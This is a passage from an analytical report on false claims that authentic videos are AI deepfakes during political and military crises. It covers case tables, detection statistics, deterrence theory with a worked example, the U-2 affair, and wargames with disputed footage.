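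Tenhundfeld and colleagues also review earlier work in which warnings about deepfakes led participants to assume that videos in general were fake. This finding supports Chesney and Citron's claim that public education feeds doubt, and it complicates proposals to use media literacy as the remedy.

*The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, in which a deepfake of someone apparently confessing to wrongdoing continued to influence viewers despite warnings that it was fake. A leader shown surrendering in a deepfake could therefore prove the video fake and still suffer some of the damage.

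### Voters, soldiers and ministers

None of these studies measured whether a minister, a general or a soldier under orders believed a fabrication claim. Their participants were mostly ordinary internet users, and nothing depended on their answers. The scandals in the studies were offensive remarks and slurred speeches, which embarrass one person. When a disputed video shows a bombed school or a missing president, people have to decide what to do next, and they are often frightened.

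Senior officials can often check claims of fabrication themselves. President Trump could send an ambassador to see Netanyahu, and no survey of the public would have predicted what Washington thought. Junior officers are less able to check. The soldiers who seized the radio station in Libreville had apparently watched the same broadcast as everyone else, and the experiments are a better guide to how people like them respond, though still a poor one.

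Schiff and colleagues warn that the effects in their experiments may fade or that rebuttals may come later, because participants answered within minutes of reading the politician's denial. This limitation matters less in a crisis than in an election. An officer deciding whether to obey an order may have only a few hours, so a claim that persuades him for an afternoon can still affect his decision.

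A fabrication claim may also influence people who aren't convinced by it. In both experiments, politicians gained support from many people who had not concluded that the evidence was fake. Likewise, a soldier who already wants the president gone might welcome a fabrication claim as a reason to act without believing it. Researchers could ask soldiers about hypothetical cases, but a realistic test would mean falsely telling serving troops that a genuine video of their president was a deepfake. Few ethics boards would approve that, and the American team avoided using even politicians who were still running for office.

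## Counts and comparisons: how these claims end

Experiments measure how people react in the minutes after a denial, but a claim of fabrication can last for weeks or years. Nobody appears to have published a dataset that records how each claim ended. The closest thing is the caseload of Witness's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, whose forensic experts have examined disputed material from journalists, fact-checkers and human rights workers since March 2023.

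### What the databases count

In 2024 a third of the Force's cases involved politicians who falsely called authentic material AI-generated, according to Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025). That is the best available figure for how common false claims are, but the total number of cases is unpublished. Witness's *Overview of TRIED*, which covers the Force's first two years, also gives only percentages. Audio made up 64% of cases, video 31% and images 5%. Detection tools failed or gave unreliable results in 36% of cases.

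In a third of cases the experts also used other methods, such as examining metadata or tracking related accounts, so they could sometimes reach an answer when the software had not. The 36% is therefore not the share of cases that stayed undetermined. Witness does not appear to have published how many items it found authentic, synthetic or impossible to judge.

The examples it has published include all three outcomes. Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* (2025) transcribes a talk in which Witness's director, Sam Gregory, described three audio cases. Two recordings of politicians proved real, and one of those politicians had dismissed his as AI. The third was a walkie-talkie conversation in which a military leader called for bombing civilians, and the Force could not tell whether it was genuine. In *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, Wojciak and anlen (2025)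 add a video that seemed to show the Russian negotiator Vladimir Medinsky making an obscene gesture during peace talks with Ukraine. Its resolution was too low for a conclusive result. They also write that mislabelling of authentic content as AI is rising faster than AI manipulation itself, but give no figures.

Incident databases are larger, but most count fakes. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, drawn from 1,114 media reports. TechRadar's *New report claims Trump is the most deepfaked US politicians* says the company Resemble.ai has listed more than 2,000 deepfake cases since March 2024. Neither total shows how often someone called a real item fake.

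The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database comes closer because it includes false allegations of deepfakes. But *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), which used the database's images and videos to test detectors, labelled every sample either fake or real, with no category for unresolved items.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news about AI into "incidents", where harm has occurred, and "hazards", where it might. OECD's *Trump Accuses Iran of Using AI for Disinformation During Wartime* classifies Trump's accusation of March 2026 as a hazard. Its AI-written explanation mentions only the harm that Iranian fakes could do. Trump was wrong about the Iranian boats, but a researcher counting entries would find this one among the warnings about AI fakes and could not tell that part of the accusation was false.

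Even professional fact-checkers are often unsure whether AI made something. AI-generated falsehoods now account for nearly a quarter of what the British charity Full Fact checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026). *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* examined 112 Full Fact articles from January 2025 to March 2026. In 33, the verdict that AI was involved was unequivocal, and in 13 it was "almost certainly" or similar. The other 66 used weaker words or did not assess the likelihood. A fact-checker can still show that a minister never announced a policy without finding out how someone made the clip. But when someone claims that an item is fabricated, the fact-checker has to determine whether the item itself is real.

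### The cases side by side

The table lists the main disputes by date. Times are counted from the claim, or from the item's release if the claim's date is uncertain.

| Claimant | Item | What the claim supported | Finding | Time to finding | Claimant's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moubamba, Gabon | Bongo's address, December 2018 | Treating the presidency as vacant | No sign of manipulation | About 8 months | None reported |
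| Army supporters, Sudan | All recordings of Hemedti, from April 2023 | Belief that the RSF had lost its leader | One message very likely authentic | Unclear | Doubt continued |
| Thiagarajan, India | Second clip, April 2023 | Denying the remarks | Authentic | Later in 2023 | None reported |
| Ardol, Sudan | Leaked conversation, 2023 | Refusing to answer for it | Authentic | Unclear | None reported |
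| Hinkle, United States | Photograph of a burned infant, October 2023 | Setting aside evidence of a killing | No sign of AI | Days | None reported |
| Philippine officials | Phone call of January 2024 | Ignoring the "new model" | None on the audio, though Carlos confirmed a call | Over 30 months so far | Not applicable |
| Opoku Prempeh's campaign, Ghana | Campaign speech, 2024 | Disowning a promise | Authentic | Unclear | Silence |
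| Hasina's lawyer, Bangladesh | Phone call of 18 July 2024 | Acquittal | Authentic | Ruling 8 months after the leak | None reported |
| Ñáñez, Venezuela | Boat strike video, September 2025 | Rejecting the US account | One tool found no manipulation | Same day | Government treated the strike as real after 9 days |
| TASS and others, Russia | Zelenskyy at Kupiansk, December 2025 | Denying a Ukrainian gain | Location matched | Unclear | None reported |
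| Opposition accounts, Iranian diaspora | Graves at Minab, March 2026 | Dismissing the state's account | Authentic | Unclear | None reported |
| Tasnim, Iran | Netanyahu's café video, March 2026 | Saying he was dead | Authentic | Days | No retraction reported |
| Trump, United States | Iranian attack boats, March 2026 | Pressure on broadcasters | Boats were real | Days at most | No retraction reported |
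| Defence ministry, Russia | Flag video from Kostiantynivka, July 2026 | Denying a Ukrainian presence | None | 140 days so far | Not applicable |
| Macron, France | Unnamed riot images, October 2026 | Answering foreign critics | None possible without an item | Not applicable | Not applicable |

In 12 of the 15 disputes, someone checked at least one disputed item, and the evidence suggested it was authentic. No claimant is known to have publicly accepted the result. The Venezuelan government came closest when it changed the subject.

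The Ghanaian case is the only one in the table in which outside examiners settled the question and the claimant stopped talking about it. Matthew Opoku Prempeh was running for vice-president when a video showed him promising small-scale miners that the government would return their seized excavators. The promise was highly controversial because illegal mining has badly damaged Ghana's forests and rivers, and his campaign said the footage was doctored.

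Agunwa and Cobbinah describe how journalists first asked two sign language interpreters what the interpreter on stage had signed, and got two different answers. The journalists then compared several videos filmed from different angles and found the same words in each. Four expert teams from the Force agreed that there was no evidence of AI, partly because AI could not yet produce a full-body fake from several angles with lips, sound and hands synchronized. That argument will weaken quickly as AI improves, but the agreement between separate recordings is still good evidence.

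### Why claims stay open

Often the claimant has already acted by the time anyone can examine the item. Manila had decided to ignore the "new model", and Caracas rejected the American account on the day it appeared. Ordinary corrections are slow too. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) found that the first Community Note on an AI-generated video on X took 11.3 hours to arrive, compared with 9.1 hours for other videos. The Hasina case supports this explanation, because the tribunal could not give its verdict until it had ruled on the recording. But speed is not enough, since people went on saying that Netanyahu was dead after Reuters promptly checked his café video.

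Sometimes the person who holds the original file has reasons to withhold it, as the Chinese embassy probably did with the Philippine call and Hasina's officials would have with hers. Such reasons explain disputes over private calls much better than disputes over public events. In Ghana, several people had filmed the speech, so no single owner could withhold the footage.

Verifying a private call doesn't always require the original recording either. The Force received a supposed leaked conversation of the former Bolivian president Evo Morales only as a recording of the audio playing on another device. Wojciak and anlen report that a native Spanish linguist recognised speech rhythms and grammatical features that helped confirm it was him.

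A claimant who is lying also has good reason to avoid a test. Grohmann and colleagues found that a false deepfake claim raised viewers' opinion of a politician, and a laboratory report could take that gain away. This explains why claimants seldom ask for tests, but it explains much less well why a claim stays open, because others can test a copy without the claimant's permission, as journalists did in Ghana. In another of the Dhaka tribunal's cases, the defence asked for a test and the judges refused.

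Disputes between states usually lack an examiner whom both sides accept. Tasnim had no reason to defer to an American forensics company, and Moscow would not defer to a Ukrainian fact-checker. Community Notes provides a rare measure of agreement between opposing sides, because X gives a note a final status only when raters who usually disagree reach the same view of it. Even there, raters mostly didn't agree. The probability of reaching a final status was 0.362 for AI-generated videos and about 0.3 for the other categories of video.

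However, claims can end without the claimant's agreement. The tribunal did not need Hasina's party to accept its ruling, and the Ghanaian newsrooms did not need the campaign's consent to publish. If the report about the Russian regiment commander is right, his superiors accepted that his videos were fake and removed him. In each case, someone with the power to decide or publish trusted the examination. Nobody is in that position over Washington and Caracas, or over Moscow and Kyiv. This is the most persuasive explanation for why disputes between states stay unresolved, but one court case, one election and one reported dismissal are little evidence for it.

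Many claims simply lapse, as the Venezuelan and Philippine ones did. A trial prevents this because it has to end in a verdict.

### What the list leaves out

The table is not good evidence that claims of fabrication are nearly always false, because these claims make news when a prominent person denies something real. True claims that are easy to check usually end as a short fact-check, like the one on the Kerch bridge video. Wojciak and anlen write that building a positive case for authenticity is far harder than showing that something is AI-generated. True claims should therefore also tend to be resolved faster than false ones.

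The share of claims that stay unresolved is just as hard to estimate. A denial that people ridicule within an hour may leave no record, so a list of known cases probably has too few quick failures. Fact-checkers may also be less likely to write about an item when they have no verdict, which would leave out some unresolved claims. The first error would make the share look too high and the second would make it look too low, and nobody knows which is larger.

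The Force's caseload has both problems. Witness's recruitment form, *Expression of interest*, says that the Force takes "some of the most difficult" cases, which should raise the share of undetermined ones. But *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) acknowledges that some of the Force's experts decline files of very low quality, such as a video that seemed to show the Philippine president taking cocaine. The result depends on whether the statistics count such files as undetermined or leave them out.

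The Political Deepfakes Incidents Database has a narrower scope. Walker, Schiff and Schiff (2024) explain in *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* that they began with English-language news and social media, mainly about the United States, and followed links from one case to the next. They left out audio at first to keep the work manageable. Five of the disputes in the table and nearly two thirds of the Force's cases concern audio wholly or partly, so a database without it misses the kind of item that politicians most often have to deny.

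Writers also exaggerate dramatic stories, such as the coup attempt in Gabon. Walker and colleagues write that the mere accusation of a deepfake "helped facilitate a coup in Gabon", and Gizmodo ran the headline *'Deepfake' Claims Helped Lead to a Coup in Gabon*. A researcher who built a list from such articles would overestimate how often fabrication claims lead to violence.

### Do most claims fail quickly?

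A sceptic could argue that most of these claims fail almost at once, and remain unresolved only for a noisy minority who will never be satisfied. Much evidence supports this. Almost none of the popular comments that Mohamed sampled under Ardol's denial expressed trust in it. Opoku Prempeh's campaign gave up. The British study judged 24 of its 112 false items harmless because too few people believed them, which suggests that audiences are not helpless, although most of those items were fakes, not denials.

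On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, where users judge whether posts are genuine, *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) found that, on posts that asked for a guess, mistakes that called real content AI outnumbered the reverse by 2.3 to 1. The bias against real posts grew over the year, while overall accuracy held steady. A vocal minority will therefore call almost any striking genuine video AI-generated, even without a politician prompting them, and reporters can find these people.

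Much of this online doubt does not make a claim unresolved, because that depends only on whether the people who had to act were still unsure. Washington had its own evidence about the infant's photograph and about Netanyahu, and the tribunal in Dhaka had ruled, so online doubt could not reopen those disputes for them, however long it lasted.

Other cases don't fit the sceptic's account. Doubt about Hemedti's videos was too common in Sudan to be a fringe view, no examiner gave a definite verdict on Bongo's address before the coup attempt, and the doubts about the Philippine call came from the government itself.

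## What theories of crisis and deterrence predict

Doubt about a video matters most when the people who have to act are unsure. Since the early Cold War, scholars have studied leaders who must act under doubt, asking why governments that would rather avoid a war end up fighting one. They wrote about missiles, mobilisation and computer attacks, so applying their theories to videos that AI might have made extends them to a new subject.

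### Fear of being struck first

The economist Thomas Schelling examined how fear alone can start a fight in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a man goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to, and this gives each a reason to fire first.

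Schelling then tested whether such fear feeds on itself when both sides calculate coolly. He gave each side 1 point, the best result, if nobody attacks, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attack at once. He then added a chance that either side attacks by mistake or through bad judgement. If that chance is 20% on each side, holding back is worth 0.64 points on average and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. If it is 80%, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The fear has no effect on what they choose as long as neither side's chance reaches 50%, but once either side's chance passes 50%, both attack.

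Schelling's model produces a gradual spiral when both sides have imperfect warning systems, which can mistake a seagull for a bomber or a bomber for a seagull. For a given budget, making one error rarer makes the other more common. A side that grows more afraid of attack will usually demand less evidence before it responds, which raises the chance that it attacks by mistake. The other side notices and does the same, and both end up worse off. Schelling found that if two sides were equally prone to unprovoked attack and had to use identical systems, they would do best to agree to have no warning system.

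Footage of missiles leaving a base can serve as a warning too, and a government can err by believing a fake or dismissing a genuine clip. When fakes are easy to make, a government has to accept more false alarms to catch the same number of real attacks. Anyone who claims that a clip is fabricated is in effect asking the government to demand more evidence.

Whether a government can wait for a disputed video to be checked depends on what it loses by waiting. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling called for forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory". A government with such forces can take a week to check a video. Officers plotting a coup usually can't, because loyal troops may arrest them first. Schelling compared the burglar problem to a gang under police pressure, whose members may inform on each other, or kill each other to avoid being informed on. Factions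 around a leader who may be dead face much the same problem, so a disputed proof-of-life video is probably more dangerous than a disputed clip of a distant village.

### Why leaders cannot simply tell each other the truth

War destroys things that both sides value, so some settlement should exist that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995) asks in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why states often fail to reach one. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects $30 from fighting, and any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than war. But if both are certain they would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split can give both that much.

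They could correct such estimates by sharing what they know, but each has reasons to bluff about its strength or hide its plans. Fearon considers a threatened state that can announce, without any penalty, which interests it would fight for. Whether or not it would really fight, the state will make whichever announcement brings the smallest demand. The other side therefore learns nothing, and the announcement doesn't change the risk of war. A signal is informative only if it has consequences that a bluffer would be unwilling to accept. Mobilising troops can meet this condition, as can a public promise that would embarrass a leader who broke it, but such steps can themselves raise the risk of war.

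A denial usually requires no risk or sacrifice. A general accused of shelling a market will call the footage fake whether or not the accusation is true, so a careful enemy should learn nothing from the claim alone.

Footage used to be more convincing than words because it was hard to make unless the event had happened. A film of soldiers in a captured town gave the enemy information about relative strength that it would not have accepted from a spokesman. As AI generators improve, an uncorroborated clip becomes more like a spokesman's claim, which a government can make whether or not it is true. A Russian unit could send Moscow much the same flag video whether or not it had taken a Ukrainian village. If each side can dismiss the other's footage, they may keep disagreeing about who is winning, which in Fearon's account makes a settlement harder to reach.

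Uncertainty need not lead to war in any given crisis. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. False fabrication claims might therefore make war more likely across many crises even if no one can show that they caused any particular war.

### Seeing what one expects

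In Fearon's model, leaders reason correctly from the information they have. The political scientist Robert Jervis argues in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) that leaders tend to fit new evidence into what they already believe, especially when the evidence is ambiguous or they feel confident. He cites an experiment in which people took longer to recognise playing cards whose suits and colours did not match, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards.

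Jervis did not think it was necessarily irrational to fit ambiguous evidence into existing beliefs. To someone with one eye closed, a nearby golf ball and a more distant basketball can form the same image on the retina, and without other clues the person has to guess which it is. He thought governments often face evidence like this and also have to allow for deception. Churchill was right about Hitler and Chamberlain was wrong, but Jervis thought both fitted each ambiguous event into the opinion they already held.

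An untestable claim that a video is fabricated makes the video more ambiguous. If Jervis is right, people will then rely more on what they already think of the governments involved. An official who considers the enemy ruthless will believe footage of an atrocity, while a colleague who thinks the government that released it habitually lies will not.

Jervis also warned that people form theories too early and then cling to them, which suggests that a claim made on the first day of a crisis can outlast a correction on the fifth. He thought observers blamed wishful thinking too readily, because expectation often explains the same behaviour. Some of the Sudanese who distrusted Hemedti's videos may have expected him to be dead, whether or not they wanted him to be. Jervis cautioned that psychologists' findings about individuals should be applied to organisations only with great care. Unlike a crowd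 or a barracks, a cabinet may have an intelligence agency whose job is to disagree with it.

### Deterrence when the attacker is uncertain

Deterrence means persuading an enemy not to attack by threatening to retaliate. The threat is less effective if the victim cannot tell whether an attack happened or who was responsible. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) modeled this problem with cyberattacks in mind.

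The model has one defender and one or more potential attackers, at most one of which gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then receives a noisy signal. It may suggest that nothing happened, or it may point, rightly or wrongly, at one of the attackers. The defender gains something by punishing the guilty party and pays a price for hitting an innocent one. It can make three kinds of mistake:

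- a false alarm, when it perceives an attack that did not happen
- a detection failure, when it misses a real one
- a misidentification, when it blames the wrong attacker

The defender retaliates when it is sure enough of an attacker's guilt. The attacker compares his gain from attacking with the extra risk of punishment that attacking brings. With a single attacker and a single kind of alarming signal, he attacks if

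x > (π₁ − π₀) × r

Here x is the attacker's gain from attacking, as a share of the harm that retaliation would do him. The signal appears with probability π₁ after an attack and π₀ without one, and the defender retaliates on seeing it with probability r. Subtracting π₀ matters because an attacker who would often face retaliation even without attacking has less to gain from restraint.

Baliga and colleagues prove that reducing false alarms never weakens deterrence and usually strengthens it. With fewer false alarms, an innocent state is safer and the defender has more reason to believe each alarm. They also find that if one state becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts towards it, so the others face less retaliation and attack more as well.

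Better information does not always improve deterrence. In one of their examples, Iran starts to detect every Israeli attack but mistakes many of them for Saudi ones. It no longer trusts alarms that point to either country, so it stops retaliating, and both then attack whenever they can. Footage that proves an explosion happened but not who caused it could weaken deterrence in the same way.

In another example, the United States learns to find a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. At first, an alarm follows 75% of attacks and 25% of quiet periods, and North Korea attacks a quarter of the time. Once investigators can find the code in some attacks, an alarm without it seems more likely to be false. The United States retaliates half as often after such alarms, and North Korea starts attacking a third of the time. Signed recordings might similarly weaken the deterrent value of unsigned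 ones, because a defender could start to treat a missing signature as evidence that nothing happened.

Someone can also forge a video signal, which raises π₀ because the alarm appears more often without an attack, and the forger can frame a third party. In Baliga and colleagues' model, an attacker who can imitate others prefers to imitate states that are aggressive and easy to identify, so someone who wanted to start a war between two other countries would do well to fake an attack by a country that everybody already suspects. An attacker can also disown a genuine video. The denial does not change the true error rates, but it can raise the defender's estimate of how often such videos are fake. It should fail if the defender knows that fakes are rare.

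### A worked example

Suppose a state will retaliate if it is at least 60% sure that an attack took place. Before it sees any evidence, it puts the chance of an attack at 20%. It knows that a certain kind of video appears after 80% of real attacks and in 5% of cases where there was no attack.

In 1,000 such cases, 200 attacks produce 160 videos, and the 800 cases without an attack produce 40. Of the 200 videos, 160 follow real attacks, so a video raises the state's belief that an attack occurred to 80%. The state then retaliates, and 40 of its 200 retaliations are mistakes.

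If cheap fakes raise the share of quiet cases that produce a video from 5% to 40%, the 800 quiet cases produce 320 videos. Only a third of all videos then follow a real attack, so a state that sees one puts the chance of an attack at 33% and does nothing. Once videos appear in more than about 13% of quiet cases, the state stops responding to them. It then starts no wars by mistake, but it also leaves every attack unpunished.

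That result assumes that the enemy keeps attacking in 20% of cases, but an enemy who noticed that nobody was retaliating would attack more often. In Baliga and colleagues' terms, the threat originally deterred anyone whose gain from attacking was below 75% of the harm from retaliation (80% minus 5%). Without retaliation, any gain is enough to make attacking worthwhile.

In the table's last column, both sides adapt. The column assumes that potential attackers' gains are spread evenly between zero and 94% of the harm from retaliation, a range that fits the original attack rate of 20%. As attacks become more common, a video becomes believable again, and the state goes back to retaliating. But the threat now deters only attackers whose gain is below 40% of the harm (80% minus 40%).

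| In 1,000 cases | Few fakes | Many fakes, enemy unchanged | Many fakes, both sides adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 200 | 200 | 573 |
| Attacks that bring retaliation | 160 | 0 | 459 |
| Retaliations by mistake | 40 | 0 | 171 |
| Belief after seeing a video | 80% | 33% | 73% |

The reduction in mistaken wars may therefore be temporary. Once attackers adapt, there are more attacks and, with these numbers, four times as many mistaken retaliations as before the fakes. A different spread of gains could make mistaken retaliations rarer than before the fakes, but the number of attacks would not fall, because of the result Baliga and colleagues prove about false alarms.

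The example leaves out all other evidence, such as a navy's own knowledge that it has lost a ship. The calculation applies best where a government cannot reach the scene, as with shelling in territory it does not control or an attack on its allies abroad. The example also treats the fakes as unrelated to the attacker, who could spread some before striking to make the genuine footage easier to dismiss.

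### How doubt could make a crisis worse

Unresolved claims of fabrication can lead a state to ignore real warnings. In the example, the state ignores 160 genuine videos once fakes are common. These claims can also weaken threats. A government that moves tanks to a border often wants its enemy to see them, since mobilisation is one of the costly signals Fearon describes. Senior commanders with satellites will probably see the tanks anyway, but a government without satellites, or a public that hears only that the pictures are fake, may not take the threat seriously until fighting starts.

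A fabrication claim may also harden public opinion. A president who has told voters that the enemy faked a video of a massacre will find it awkward to negotiate compensation for the killings. Schelling writes that wars can begin when two governments commit to positions from which neither will back down. Fearon notes that leaders sometimes deliberately make it politically harder for themselves to back down, so that a threat is believable. A fabrication claim can have the same effect by accident, because a leader who admits that the video was real also admits having accused the other side falsely.

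Finally, unresolved claims delay agreement on the facts a settlement would have to cover. A ceasefire in Ukraine would need a line on a map, and the two armies have published rival videos of the same towns. If both governments privately knew who held each town, the videos would do little harm to negotiations. But a leader who believes his own side's fakes, as Putin may, could reject terms he would otherwise accept.

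### How doubt could calm a crisis

Doubt can also help a government that does not want to fight. By calling a video of an attack fake, the government can claim it has nothing to avenge. The political scientist Austin Carson develops this argument most fully in *Secret Wars* (2018), a study of secret military interventions in which he examines why enemies sometimes help each other keep secrets.

During the Korean War, the Soviet Union covertly sent between 40,000 and 70,000 people to fight in the air war and operate anti-aircraft defences. H-Diplo | ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), a set of reviews of Carson's book, recounts that American intelligence soon detected them and the US government deliberately kept quiet. Carson argues that it did so because both governments wanted to keep the war limited. In his account, publicity would have strengthened those at home who wanted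 to hit back harder, and by staying silent Washington signalled to Moscow that it accepted the limits. Lawfare notes that by "collusion" Carson mostly means tacit cooperation of this kind. His earlier article on Korea, *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), treats secrecy as a way to create limits that can last.

The argument has some support beyond Korea. According to the reviewer John Schuessler, it correctly explains both the outcome of 12 of the 16 interventions that Carson examined and how they came about. But Schuessler sees a tension in the argument, because it requires escalation to be so damaging that every major power wants to avoid it, yet likely enough that they go to great lengths to prevent it. Another reviewer, Dan Reiter, asks why a public denial should matter when everyone concerned knows the truth.

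Applying the argument to fabrication claims is risky for two reasons. First, Washington and Moscow both knew who was flying the planes over Korea, so their silence hid this from the public but not from decision-makers. With a disputed video, a government may not know whether the attack happened, and calling the video fake may prolong that government's uncertainty. Second, a government that claims fabrication accuses the other side of forgery, which it would not do by staying silent. A government that wants to calm a crisis might do better to say that it is still studying the footage.

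### The Venezuelan strike

Venezuela's response to the American boat strike of September 2025 is mixed evidence for the calming argument. Caracas called the video fake and its forces did not attack American ones, but Venezuelan jets flew over an American destroyer in the same week, so the claim did not keep the government from taking risks.

If the fabrication claim had been the reason for the Venezuelan government's restraint, we would expect it to have retaliated once it dropped the claim and accepted that the strike was real. Instead, it only announced deployments within Venezuela. More likely, it held back throughout because it was much weaker than the United States.

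Carson's theory also requires both sides to maintain the pretence. Moscow hid its pilots and Washington let it do so, but Trump published the footage of the strike himself, so Caracas could not keep up its pretence.

The case does not support the destabilising argument any better. The fabrication claim did not hide the warning for long, since the deployments came within nine days. Maduro's government does not seem to have suffered politically at home for changing its story. The two governments went on disputing who the dead men were, which no test of the video could have shown. American forces captured Maduro the following January, but there is no evidence that the claim contributed to that.

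In Fearon's terms, Caracas risked almost nothing by calling the video fake, so the claim gave Washington no information about whether Venezuela would fight. The deployments were a little more informative, because moving troops costs money. The model of Baliga and colleagues hardly applies, because the attacker announced the attack. False claims of fabrication can affect deterrence more when the attacker stays silent and the victim cannot send someone to look, and neither was true of the boat strike.

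### What settled the U-2 dispute

The United States had flown U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union since 1956. Soviet radar tracked them, and Moscow protested in diplomatic notes, but it mostly avoided raising the flights publicly because that would have meant admitting it could not shoot them down. This arrangement resembles those Carson describes.

On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk. American officials assumed that the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was dead. NASA said that a weather research plane had gone missing after its pilot reported trouble with his oxygen, and showed reporters a U-2 with NASA markings. On 5 May the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his forces had shot down an American plane, but did not mention that they had captured the pilot. The State Department repeated the cover story. On 7 May Khrushchev revealed that he had parts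 of the plane and that the pilot was "alive and kicking". By that evening Washington had conceded that a U-2 had probably flown over Soviet territory, and on 11 May President Eisenhower took responsibility for the programme.

Pictures had not settled the matter. Besides the American plane in false markings, there was a Soviet photograph that was supposed to show the U-2's wreckage. Kelly Johnson, who had designed the aircraft at Lockheed, said the wreckage was from a different plane.

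American officials had known about Powers's flight all along, but on 7 May they learned that Moscow could prove it to everyone else. Powers could name his unit and base and describe his route, and the Americans could not disown a man whose wife and parents were waiting for him. The profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* describes a distinction that Jervis drew in 1970 between signals that are easy to send and "indices", which demand too much, or are too much a part of someone, to be easily faked. Unlike a photograph of wreckage, a living pilot comes close to being an index.

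Khrushchev's timing also mattered, because he waited to reveal that Powers was alive until American officials had committed themselves to details the pilot could contradict. If he had revealed this on 5 May, Washington could have adjusted its story before repeating it.

In 2026, a government could dismiss film of a captured pilot's confession as AI-generated. It would have more trouble dismissing a public trial like the one Moscow held for the U-2 pilot Francis Gary Powers in August 1960, which foreign reporters and his wife and parents attended. Few present-day disputes have a comparable witness. A video of a flag in a ruined town has no witness whom both armies would recognise, and the Chinese embassy could not have proved its account of the Philippine phone call by producing Vice Admiral Carlos, because he disputed that account.

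Proof ended the dispute about the flight but made relations worse. Khrushchev had said he was willing to believe that Eisenhower knew nothing about it, which would have let both men keep up part of the pretence. After Eisenhower took responsibility, Khrushchev demanded an apology at the Paris summit in mid-May. Eisenhower refused, and the summit collapsed.

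## Crisis simulations and the effect of wider AI use

Researchers use wargames and scenario exercises, in which people play leaders or their staff during an invented crisis, to study how officials respond to evidence they can't check. No published game seems to directly test a false fabrication claim by giving players an authentic recording that an adversary calls fake. The closest games use fake videos, videos of uncertain authenticity, or messages that players can't authenticate.

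### Games with fake or disputed videos

*Finding Deepfakes* (Brennan, Sutherlin and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that mid-career officers and officials studying at the US National Defense University played in September 2023. For about 90 minutes, they acted as the staff of an intelligence agency, in roles such as data scientist, lawyer, senior analyst and deputy director. Analysts had run a fictional detector, FakeFinder, on a video that mattered greatly in an international dispute, and the team learned that the detector might be unreliable. The moderator then raised the pressure by announcing that, in the scenario, China was about to invade Taiwan.

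The designers based the detector's flaw on a real test. In 2021 IQT, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, tested several open-source detectors. One was six times more likely to call a genuine video fake if it showed an East Asian face rather than a White one. In a real Taiwan crisis, that flaw would support false claims of fabrication.

Colonel Lisa Pagano-Wallace, an intelligence officer for 20 years, played the senior analyst. She tried to keep the team's stated confidence at medium or low and to get time for human analysts to check the result. Once an invasion seemed imminent, the other players argued about the danger of not reporting the video. The team sent the intelligence up and was wrong, and the president's adviser rebuked them. The team had probably vouched for a fake, since Pagano-Wallace had been urging the deputy director to be less certain that the video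 was real. This account comes from two players' recollections of one session, and the designers chose the pressures. The session illustrates how a deadline can lower the standard of proof, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

NATO ran its own experiment in late 2025, using fakes made by Reality Defender, the detector company that had examined the Tamil Nadu recordings. Rauschenbach, in *Reality Defender Joins NATO’s Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*, writes that experienced war planners received detailed, verified reports of no imminent threat, along with output from hostile AI tools and a fabricated news video. The planners repeatedly set the accurate reports aside, and at one point ordered military action because of the video.

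Rauschenbach runs the company's public sector business, and she concludes that armed forces need automated detection, which the company sells. She doesn't say how many planners took part or describe a comparison group that saw the same reports without the video, so the result is weak evidence of how much the video mattered. The planners also believed something false, whereas a false claim of fabrication can lead people to reject something true.

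BFBS Creative's training game *Fault lines* more closely resembles the problem a spokesman faces. In the game, a video seems to show NATO troops shooting unarmed civilians during an exercise in a Baltic country, and it has more than 12 million views by 8:30 a.m. Early analysis suggests a deepfake, but forensic teams need at least four hours to confirm it. A spokesman who calls the video fake at 9 a.m. and learns at 1 p.m. that it is real will have falsely claimed fabrication in good faith. BFBS Creative has not published how players handle this.

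Two other exercises tested how institutions respond to fakes. The Washington Times (2024) reported on a mock US election day in which former officials, civil society leaders and technology executives faced deepfake calls and videos about closed polling stations in Arizona and dumped ballots in Miami. The players knew the material was AI-made, but it spread widely before anyone debunked it. In 2026, at a three-day exercise in Bydgoszcz, Poland, Ukrainian specialists attacked a fictional state with power cuts, floods, a banking failure and AI-generated social media posts. According to FDD's *AI Is Outpacing NATO's Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026), the NATO teams defended critical systems in two of three scenarios. But Lieutenant Colonel Yvonne Rotter of the German armed forces said that ministries "don't always align their communication". The Philippine government showed the same weakness in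 2024, when one official raised the possibility of a deepfake and others prepared a wiretapping complaint.

### Nuclear scenarios

The most relevant nuclear exercise, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026), took place in Geneva on 18 February 2026. Diplomats, policy experts and technologists played four fictional nuclear-armed countries. In the scenario, damage to undersea cables cut the internet and secure military links, and further failures followed over several turns.

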